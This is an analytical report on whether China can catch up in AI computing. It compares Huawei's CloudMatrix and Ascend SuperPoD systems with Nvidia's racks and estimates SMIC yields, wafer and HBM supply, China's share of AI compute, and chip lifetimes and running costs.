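The first was CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei also sells as the Atlas 900 A3. It joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 ordinary processors. The chips fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold switches. Copper cables can't carry such fast signals across that many racks, so Huawei uses optical links. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports 14 transceivers per chip. Zuo and colleagues report that sending data between servers, rather than within one, lowers the transfer rate by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

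Nvidia's closest equivalent at the time was the GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The comparison below uses figures from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The power figures are estimates by Patel and colleagues.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
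|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,228 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Watts per trillion operations per second | 1.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 |

Huawei built a faster machine than Nvidia's from much slower chips, but it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. This is the best evidence for the third premise of the catch-up argument. It is better evidence of Huawei's networking skill than of China's ability to replace TSMC, because a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC logic and Korean memory in the 910C.

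Peak speed is a poor measure of useful work. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, measured how fast the system runs DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts" model, whose layers contain 256 blocks called experts and use only eight of them for any token. The test used 96 chips for prefill and 160 for decode. The decode chips contain 320 dies, each of which held one expert. Of these dies, 256 held the original experts, 32 held spare copies of busy ones, and 32 held copies of an expert that every token uses. Each chip therefore had little to read from memory, but the system had to send every token to the right dies and collect the results.

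Each 910C ran prefill at 5,655 tokens per second, compared with a published 6,288 on an H100. The paper's abstract gives 6,688 for the 910C, which is a projection for perfectly balanced work. Decode ran at 1,943 tokens per second per chip, compared with 2,172 on an H100. Both decode figures assume that the system correctly guesses an extra token 70% of the time. On these figures, a 910C does about 90% as much work as an H100, though its peak 8-bit speed is only about 75% as high.

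That is a good result for Huawei, but the comparison is with a chip from 2022. The paper does not compare CloudMatrix with the GB200, the system it was built to rival. The network test also favored CloudMatrix. With 256 participants, collecting the experts' results took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 360 on Nvidia's H800, but the H800 is the version Nvidia slowed down for export, and the test connected it through an ordinary cluster network. Lockwood cites a lower outside estimate for the 910C, a report that DeepSeek's research put it at 60% of an H100 for inference, which means running a trained model.

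Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025. A year later the number had passed 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), which suggests that Chinese customers find them useful. Other Chinese companies have followed. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported that almost every major computing vendor showed supernodes at a Shanghai conference in July.

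### From hundreds of chips to thousands

The next machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can hold up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Huawei gives its output as 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) at 8-bit precision. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) reports that the machine Huawei exhibited in July 2026 was an eighth of that size. Huawei said in September that the 950 systems had entered commercial use, but did not say how large they were.

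Xu boasted that the full machine would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's first Rubin rack and 6.7 times the computing power. Xu counted Nvidia's dies, and each Rubin package has two, so Huawei would need 114 times as many packages to reach 6.7 times the computing power. Each Rubin package therefore has 17 times the computing power of an Ascend 950DT.

Huawei's training forecast also reflects the 950's smaller dies. Xu expected the full 950 SuperPoD to train a model 17 times as fast as CloudMatrix, with 21 times as many chips. Each 950DT would therefore do about 20% less training work than a 910C.

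The SuperPoD for the Ascend 960 would produce the same 8 exaflops with half as many chips, or about 2 petaflops per chip. It would have 4,096 chips and up to a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of memory, according to 杨 (2026) in *2026华为全联接大会*. The air-cooled version is due in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth, according to 董 (2026) in *华为全联接大会*. Huawei has also announced a larger design with 15,488 chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, puts such a cluster at 120 exaflops, which per chip matches the 4-bit speed of the 960PR.

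A GB200 rack performs 0.36 exaflops at 8 bits, so 22 racks would match the 960 SuperPoD's performance. They would contain 1,600 chips and draw about 3.2 megawatts. Nvidia's newer Rubin rack performs 1.2 exaflops, according to Notebookcheck, so fewer than seven would be enough, with about 480 chips.

Huawei has not published the SuperPoD's power use, but two rough estimates both come to about 6 megawatts. The first assumes that each of the 4,096 chips, with its share of the rest of the system, draws as much power as in CloudMatrix. The second is based on the card with the slower 950PR chip, which draws up to 600 watts for 0.8 petaflops. At that rate, the 960 chip's 2 petaflops would take about 1.5 kilowatts, before counting the network and cooling. The SuperPoD would then use almost twice as much power as the GB200 racks, which came out more than two years earlier. Even if a Rubin rack drew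 double the power of a GB200 rack, Huawei would need about three times as much power as Nvidia for the same output.

New optics have already reduced the total. Huawei is replacing 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger units mounted close to the chips, and 董 reports that this saves more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 130 watts per chip, which gives some idea of how much power the links use.

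### Delays and failures

More chips can replace faster ones only while the work divides cleanly. Suppose that each step of a job takes 8 milliseconds of arithmetic and 2 milliseconds of waiting for data from other chips. A follower whose chips are one-eighth as fast needs eight times as many to keep the arithmetic at 8 milliseconds. If the larger network raises the waiting time to 4 milliseconds, the arithmetic has to shrink to 6, and the follower needs almost 11 times as many chips. If waiting alone takes 10 milliseconds, no number of chips is enough. (These times are illustrative.)

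Software can make up for some of the delay by working on one batch of data while another is in transit. Zuo and colleagues improved prefill performance by 23–31% this way. But distance still sets a minimum delay. Xu says the new links can span more than 200 metres. Light takes about a microsecond to travel that far through glass fibre, and any switches add to the delay.

In CloudMatrix, as in Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time without congestion, but the larger SuperPoDs lose this advantage. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't maintain it across 8,192 chips. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full machine, and traffic between distant chips has to share links. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, but not how much data can cross from one half of the machine to the other, which a customer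 would need to know for a job that spans the whole machine.

This handicap does not rule out large systems. Google connects 9,216 of its own AI chips in a single system, where speed also depends on where the chips sit. Nvidia's customers face a similar problem with fewer chips, because a Blackwell chip's bandwidth falls to one-ninth once data leaves the 72-chip rack. Nvidia's advantage is that its 72 strong chips can finish much more of a job within the rack than weaker chips could.

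Clusters with more chips also fail more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 Nvidia chips, the cluster stopped 419 times in 54 days, 陶 notes, or nearly eight times a day. That is about one interruption per chip every five and a half years. Matching the 8-bit performance of 16,000 Rubin chips would take over 130,000 Ascend 960DTs. At Meta's failure rate, that cluster would stop about 65 times a day, or every 22 minutes.

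Engineers can reduce the damage by saving the training run's state often and keeping spare chips ready. Huawei says it has made its optical links 100 times more reliable and claims 99.8% availability for the 960 SuperPoD, which would still mean about 17 hours of downtime a year. Nobody outside the company has tested either claim on a full-sized machine.

### Training and software

Running a finished model is easier than training one, because separate groups of chips can serve different users and a failure affects only some of them. DeepSeek's R2 was the most prominent attempt by an outside laboratory to train a leading model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a single training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

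Huawei has had more success with its own models, training the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE on Ascend chips. This shows that the hardware can handle a large training run when the people who designed it also write the software. It is weaker evidence about whether an ordinary customer could do the same, or how much longer the run took than it would have on Nvidia's chips.

The difference comes largely from CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. CANN translates a developer's program into instructions for the chip, and a poor translation leaves arithmetic units idle. Software quality can affect performance more than several years of hardware progress. In one SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

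Software is also the part of the gap Huawei has the best chance of closing, since export controls do not stop anyone from writing it. Huawei has published most of CANN's code, and the 950 supports a style of programming closer to Nvidia's. Chinese laboratories that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix the faults in Huawei's software, though for now they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

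### Whether cheap electricity makes up for the inefficiency

According to Tom's Hardware, the extra power matters less than it seems because Chinese companies can't buy the GB200 and electricity in China has become cheaper. The second reason can be checked with the figures for CloudMatrix.

A machine that draws 559 kilowatts all year uses 4.9 million kilowatt-hours, which cost about $390,000 at an assumed price of 8 cents each. Lockwood gives the price of the system as $8.2 million, so a year's electricity comes to just under 5% of the purchase price. Enough GB200 racks to match its 16-bit output would use about $170,000 of electricity a year. The system's inefficiency therefore costs around $220,000 a year, or 2.7% of the purchase price.

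Future Nvidia chips will be more efficient, but that can't increase the financial penalty much. Even if Nvidia's chips used no power, the owner of a CloudMatrix would pay only $390,000 a year more for electricity. Chip prices matter far more. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, which makes 4-bit arithmetic 3.4 times as expensive on Huawei's chip. Memory bandwidth costs about the same on both, so the 950DT is much better value for decode than for training.

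Supplying the power in one place is harder than paying for it. Huawei says it can connect 512,000 of its Ascend 960 chips into one cluster. At the per-chip rate estimated for the SuperPoD, they would draw about 750 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A developer would need a grid connection and a cooling plant large enough for that load.

These amounts of power are small compared with China's total electricity use, which exceeds 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of over 1,100 gigawatts. Chips that could together do as much arithmetic as ten million H100s would draw about 18 gigawatts at CloudMatrix's efficiency and 8 gigawatts at the GB200's. The higher figure is 1.6% of China's average use. Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 production to equal fewer than one million H100s.

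## Yield, wafer capacity and memory supply

China has enough electricity to run weaker chips in very large numbers. The fourth premise of the catch-up argument is that China can also make that many. Every AI chip needs working logic dies and memory to supply them with data, and a shortage of either limits production.

### From wafers to working dies

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures 665, so 106 of them would fit by area alone. But square dies waste space along a round edge, and a standard formula allows for this:

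dies per wafer = wafer area ÷ die area − wafer circumference ÷ √(2 × die area)

For the 910B, that is 106 − 26, or 80 dies.

Only some of these work. A speck of dust or a misprinted line can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to catch one. If defects land at random, the share of dies that escape them all is:

yield = e^(−die area × defect density)

Raising the defect density from 0.1 to 0.5 per square centimetre cuts the yield of a 6-square-centimetre die from 55% to 5%, leaving one-eleventh as many working dies. Increasing the die's area by some factor lowers yield as much as increasing defect density by the same factor, because yield depends on the product of the two.

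The table applies both formulas to three of Huawei's dies.

| Die | Dies per wafer | Working dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 phone chip (140 mm²) | 449 | 390 | 339 | 223 |
| Ascend 950 (400 mm²) | 143 | 96 | 64 | 19 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C (665 mm²) | 80 | 41 | 21 | 3 |

Huawei accepted a slower chip in the Ascend 950 because it gets more total computing power from each wafer. The 910C and the 950 both need two dies. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer supplies enough dies for about 10 of the 910C or 32 of the 950. Measured in H100s, the 950 has a little over a third less computing power than the 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides about twice as much in total as a wafer of 910Cs.

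Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies free of defects than the formula predicts. Some faulty dies are also usable, because most of an AI die consists of identical cores, and a factory can switch off a bad core and sell the die. For example, the 665 mm² die with an average of two defects has a yield of 14%. If 25 identical cores cover 80% of the die and the buyer accepts up to two bad ones, the die is usable when the other 20% of its area has no defects (a 67% chance) and the cores have at most two (a 78% chance). This raises the yield to just over half, and the die loses no more than 8% of its speed.

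SMIC's extra patterning steps lower yield by giving each wafer more chances to pick up a defect. Assembly causes further losses. The 910C combines two logic dies with eight stacks of memory. If each of these ten parts had a 98% chance of surviving assembly, 82% of packages would work. With 20 parts per package, only 67% would. Epoch AI assumes an assembly yield of 80% for the 910C.

### What SMIC's yield might be

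SMIC does not publish its yields, and most of the available estimates are second-hand. The Japanese bank Mizuho estimated a yield of about 30% for Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Morgan Stanley put the 910B's yield at 30% in 2025 and expected it to reach 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports that only one in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, meets the target.

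Under the yield formula, a 30% yield on a 665 mm² die implies 0.18 defects per square centimetre, and a 70% yield implies 0.05. SMIC would therefore have to eliminate about 70% of its defects in two years to meet Morgan Stanley's forecast, unless designers also become more willing to accept dies with disabled cores. At a 70% yield, the same wafers would supply more than twice as many chips as at 30%.

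SMIC's yields on phone chips are a poor guide to its yields on AI chips, which have larger dies. In an example from Epoch AI, the defect density that gives a 137 mm² phone die a 70% yield would give an 800 mm² die a yield of only 12%. At the same density, the 910B's die would yield 18%, close to the figure for Cambricon.

The estimates for large dies run from about 20% to 30%, and they predate the Ascend 950. They may also use different definitions of yield, which can include or exclude dies with disabled cores. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about SMIC's progress in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), though it still assumes lower yields than TSMC's.

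SMIC also makes chips more slowly than TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites a JPMorgan estimate that a 910C takes eight months to make, six for the wafer and two for packaging. TSMC needs 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging. A slower line takes longer to produce finished chips after new machines are installed. It also slows improvements in yield, because engineers wait longer to see whether a change has worked.

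### How many advanced wafers China makes

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. In February 2026, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* cited a Nikkei report that put the whole country's output below 20,000 wafers a month.

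Slow production may explain part of the gap. Capacity measures what the machines could process, while output reflects wafers started about six months earlier. This delay can hardly explain all of the gap, though, and the true figure remains uncertain.

Advanced production is a small share of SMIC's total capacity on either estimate. AnySilicon puts that capacity at the equivalent of 1.097 million 8-inch wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer, so this equals about 490,000 of the larger wafers. Advanced production would take up 4% of the total on Nikkei's figure and 9% on the SemiAnalysis figure for the end of 2025.

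China plans to expand quickly. Nikkei's sources described a target of 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years, and some mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. TrendForce (2025) cites a Financial Times report that SMIC would double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. The same report described three factories dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, which could together exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines at that time. According to TrendForce, SMIC spent $8.1 billion on new plant and equipment in 2025 and expected to spend about the same in 2026. That money also pays for its much larger business in older chips.

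Even at the low estimate of 20,000 wafers a month and a 30% yield, China could make 5.8 million 910B dies a year, enough for 2.9 million 910Cs. By comparison, Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025.

But phones use many of the same wafers. One wafer supplies more than 300 phone chips at a 70% yield but only 12 of the 910C at 30%. Patel and colleagues note that phone chips have therefore been the better business for SMIC. If Huawei needed 40 million phone chips a year (an illustrative figure), they would take almost 11,000 wafers a month. The remaining wafers would make about 1.4 million 910Cs if no other designer received any.

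Analysts disagree about how close logic is to being the bottleneck. JPMorgan expected local factories to supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, enough for about 400,000 two-die chips in the second year. In a far more optimistic SemiAnalysis scenario, reported by Tom's Hardware, half of SMIC's advanced capacity could supply over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026, even at a yield below 50%. That die count looks too high for that yield. Half of 60,000 wafers a month for three months is 90,000 wafers, which hold 7.2 million dies, so reaching 5 million would take a yield of about 70%.

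### Who gets the wafers

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Huawei is the largest customer competing for that capacity, and its rivals include Cambricon, MetaX and Biren. JPMorgan expected Cambricon's supply of large dies from SMIC to grow from at most 30,000 in 2025 to between 300,000 and 350,000 in 2026.

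SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and has been able to raise its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least the middle of 2028. But that forecast covers the whole industry, and Zhao attributed the latest growth to power, memory and controller chips that AI systems also need, so SMIC's record sales are weak evidence of a jump in 7 nm output.

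Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to a competitor, the Shanghai chipmaker Hua Hong, and its affiliate Huali because the Chinese government told it to. Huali planned to be able to make a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. Biren was preparing a chip for the line, and the toolmaker SiCarrier was helping with equipment. At 3,000 wafers a month and a 30% yield, Huali could supply about 860,000 910B-sized dies a year. That would help a smaller chip designer a great deal, but a new line usually starts with a lower yield.

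### The dies Huawei got from TSMC

Much of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 did not depend on SMIC's yield. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million Ascend dies for a Chinese company that was secretly acting for Huawei. RAND estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about a million H100s. Epoch AI identifies the company as Sophgo and estimates that the wafers cost roughly $500 million. Tom's Hardware calculates that the dies would be enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs.

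At a 30% yield, SMIC would have needed about 120,000 wafers to make the same number of dies, which is six months of China's entire advanced output based on Nikkei's figure.

This stock makes Huawei's past production a misleading guide to what China can make alone. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire says TSMC may have made nearly all of the 910B and 910C dies. Patel and colleagues disagree and describe substantial production at SMIC during 2025. They expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026, so the Ascend 950 is a much better test of what SMIC can make.

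### Why memory is a separate limit

A chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory for each token it produces. A 910C can read 3.2 terabytes a second, so if a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the chip can produce at most about 46 tokens a second for one user. This takes less than 1% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed, so a faster logic die would not raise the limit.

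Serving many users at once makes better use of a chip's arithmetic units, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each user. But the chip also has to store and reread a record of each user's conversation, so its memory capacity limits how many users can share it, and its memory bandwidth limits how quickly they get their answers.

HBM supplies this bandwidth. Each stack links eight or more dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, through thousands of vertical connections.

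Slower progress in logic chips does little to help a country that lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because other companies make HBM with different processes and are still improving it quickly. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips nearly triples from Blackwell to Rubin. Chinese officials seem to regard memory as the tighter constraint. In trade talks in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, they asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

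### The stockpile and how Huawei stretched it

The HBM controls of December 2024 gave suppliers almost a month to comply. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month. Earlier shipments and other suppliers brought China's total to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

In one forecast, Huawei would run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2025. The Chinese memory maker CXMT would supply only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, so production would fall sharply. With unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million of them.

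Production appears to have risen instead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and a Wall Street Journal report gave the same figure. Epoch AI divides them by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
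| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

SemiAnalysis was about right on Chinese HBM, which supports only 16% of these chips. But it did not expect Huawei to build half of its chips without HBM, and had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR gets around the HBM shortage by specialising in prefill. This makes SMIC's supply of logic dies more of a constraint again, because chips without HBM still need them.

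The smuggling figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI infers them partly from unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's chips, and calls the result speculative. In its model, Huawei uses up the rest of the stockpile during 2026.

### China's own HBM

CXMT is China's best hope of replacing the stockpile. It already makes a lot of ordinary DRAM, and Patel and colleagues expected it to process 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, just under 15% of the world's total. But it has difficulty turning those wafers into HBM, which requires vertical connections through each die and a reliable way to stack the dies.

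Reports of CXMT's progress on HBM have been mixed. In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and was three to four years behind the leaders. By April 2026, the Korean press doubted that it would mass-produce HBM3 that year (Tsai, *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*). CXMT then reportedly began making small volumes of the next version, HBM3E. The Korean company SK hynix had started mass-producing HBM3E about two years earlier, in 2024, according to The Investor.

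That comparison overstates CXMT's progress, because it compares a trial run with mass production. Notebookcheck describes CXMT's yields as negligible so far, though the company has moved quickly from trials to volume production before. Samsung and SK hynix are already sending customers samples of HBM4E, two versions later.

Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024, and Japanese suppliers could still sell it equipment for the vertical connections in HBM stacks. Chinese companies are also developing machines to assemble the stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

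Huawei has its own memory designs for the Ascend 950, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, but another company must still make the DRAM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory resembles the low-power kind used in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic for HBM. Epoch attributes the 950DT's faster memory mainly to CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC.

Huawei's roadmap depends on these suppliers improving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that they would need to make memory between HBM3E and HBM4 to give the Ascend 970 its planned memory bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes a second in 2028.

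### Lithography machines

New factories need more DUV machines, and multi-patterning increases the number because each wafer passes through them more often. China still depends on ASML for the important ones, immersion machines, which have water between the lens and the wafer. Patel and colleagues write that ASML's NXT:1980 series can make 7 nm chips and that ASML is allowed to sell it in China, even to certain SMIC factories. Tom's Hardware describes one model in the series as available to Chinese buyers in general but not to SMIC, and the newer NXT:2000i as restricted.

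Chinese companies have prepared for tighter rules by buying early. American controls often take effect months before matching Dutch or Japanese ones, and Chinese buyers place rush orders in between. Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to SemiAnalysis. Stockpiled machines last longer than stockpiled memory, but they still need spare parts and skilled maintenance, so suppliers keep some influence after the sale.

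Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is the leading Chinese maker of lithography machines. In November 2026 it exhibited a model of a new "dry" machine, which has air between the lens and the wafer. SMEE said several units were already running in Chinese logic and memory factories and had processed more than 10 million wafers. Ma's article in the state-run Global Times repeats these figures from the company's statement.

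Dry machines can replace only some of the imported ones. In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, so with 193 nm light the finest possible pitch is about 97 nm. Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 128 and 148 nm on N+3's wiring layers M7 to M11, which a dry machine could print in one exposure. Layers M4 to M6 have pitches of 80 to 82 nm and need an immersion machine. Using dry machines for the coarser layers could free imported equipment for these finer ones.

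China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype earlier that year, with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips, although a follower that can study a finished machine should need less time. Epoch AI judged in 2026 that Chinese EUV machines will probably not be ready until after 2030. They are therefore unlikely to add much to the supply of AI chips this decade.

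### How much computing power China makes

The research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Tencent Technology's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them, or 55%, and Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million, or 41%. Huawei led the Chinese companies with 812,000. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, shipped 265,000, while Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 each.

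These numbers overstate how close Chinese companies are to Nvidia, because they count a small card the same as a top data-centre chip. IDC probably includes many of Nvidia's weaker cards, since its figure of 2.2 million would otherwise be almost half of the 4.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI says Nvidia sold worldwide. The Chinese total also includes chips with foreign dies and memory.

IDC's figure for Huawei helps settle a disagreement about volume, because it almost exactly matches SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000 Ascend chips. The US Commerce Department had predicted 200,000 Chinese AI chips for 2025, and sources familiar with Huawei's plans had said 300,000 to 400,000.

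To compare computing power in a common unit, McGuire uses total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Epoch AI instead converts each chip's speed into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The table gives Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
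|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% | – |
| McGuire, median case | under 3% | – | 1% | – |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | – | under 4% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | – | about 0.5% | – | about 1% |

McGuire's high case assumes 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, twice as many as the median case. The high case was more accurate for that year.

McGuire's high case and Epoch AI's estimate both put the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at about 4% of Nvidia's, partly by coincidence, because McGuire's figures are higher for both companies. McGuire has Huawei making 2 million chips, equal to about 1.3 million H100s, while Epoch AI has it making 1.5 million, equal to 880,000. McGuire also assumes that Nvidia makes more chips (6.75 million, compared with Epoch AI's 5.9 million) and that each has more computing power. A 4% share implies that Nvidia's output equals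 more than 30 million H100s, compared with 23 million in Epoch AI's estimate. If Huawei reached McGuire's high figure and Nvidia only Epoch AI's, the share would be nearly 6%, the top of Epoch AI's range.

Epoch AI's much lower figure for Chinese HBM excludes the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR. It shows how weak Huawei's position would be if it relied only on Chinese HBM, but it understates what China can make without imports, because Chinese factories can also make the 950PR's slower memory.

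Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80% of China's AI computing power. On that assumption, all Chinese designers together would produce the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2026, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output. The gap between China and the rest of the world is wider, because Google, AMD and others also design AI chips.

More memory alone would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia in total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and that Nvidia's chips deliver 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia an advantage of almost 200 times. By 2028 its advantage in memory should fall to 11 times as CXMT expands. But its advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, mostly because its chips will have improved faster, so the total gap would still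 be about 100 times. The forecast is sensitive to how much memory Nvidia puts in its 2028 chips, since less memory per chip means more computing power per gigabyte.

Huawei does better against Nvidia when measured by memory bandwidth. With Chinese HBM alone, its total memory bandwidth would grow from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China processes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That would be at least 13 times its estimated output in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

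## How long existing AI chips stay competitive

China makes so few AI chips that the ones it already has matter a great deal. The last premise of the catch-up argument includes the claim that slower scaling lets AI chips already in use keep their value for longer. Whether this is true depends on what counts as the end of a chip's life. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks, and its economic life ends when it costs more to run than it earns. Its competitive life ends when its owner can no longer use it to keep up with the leading AI developers, which can happen while the chip still works and makes money.

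### How often chips fail

The head of infrastructure at Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips are fully used. Some investors believe that busy AI chips wear out within one to three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces that belief to a single earlier post, from 2024, that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect.

Replacement records from Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, suggest that most A100s and H100s would last five years. Its operators replaced six cards in all, among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Zeoli calculates yearly rates of 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. Six cards are a small sample, but even if H100s failed five times as often, about 80% of them would last five years. The figures from Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 seem to support the pessimists, but they count interruptions,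 and most memory errors need only a restart. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the run's 419 interruptions and faulty memory caused another 72, which together come to about nine a year for every hundred chips.

Cloud companies usually retire GPUs for other reasons. Microsoft's Azure withdrew the V100 after eight years, and Google Cloud closed its last P100s in September 2026 after about nine. Software support can also end. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its CUDA software in 2025, eight years after launch.

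### When to switch a chip off

An owner should keep a chip running as long as its output is worth more than it costs to run. The purchase price doesn't matter for this decision, because the owner has already spent the money. For a rented chip, the rule is:

keep it while rent per hour × hours rented > yearly cost of electricity, space and upkeep

An H100 and its share of the server and network draw about 1.4 kilowatts. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, running them all year costs 1.4 × 8,760 × 0.08, or about $980. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100's rent at $2.95 an hour in late November. If customers rent the chip 70% of the time, it earns about $18,100 a year. Electricity takes 5% of that, and the rent would cover the power bill unless it fell below 16 cents an hour.

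Housing an AI chip in a data centre costs more than powering it. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.36 an hour in space and $0.05 in power. Data centres charge for space largely by the power a customer reserves, so an H100 might cost twice as much to house. That would bring its running cost to about $7,300 a year. Renting out an H100 at today's prices would still bring in two and a half times that amount, and the break-even rental price would be about $1.19 an hour.

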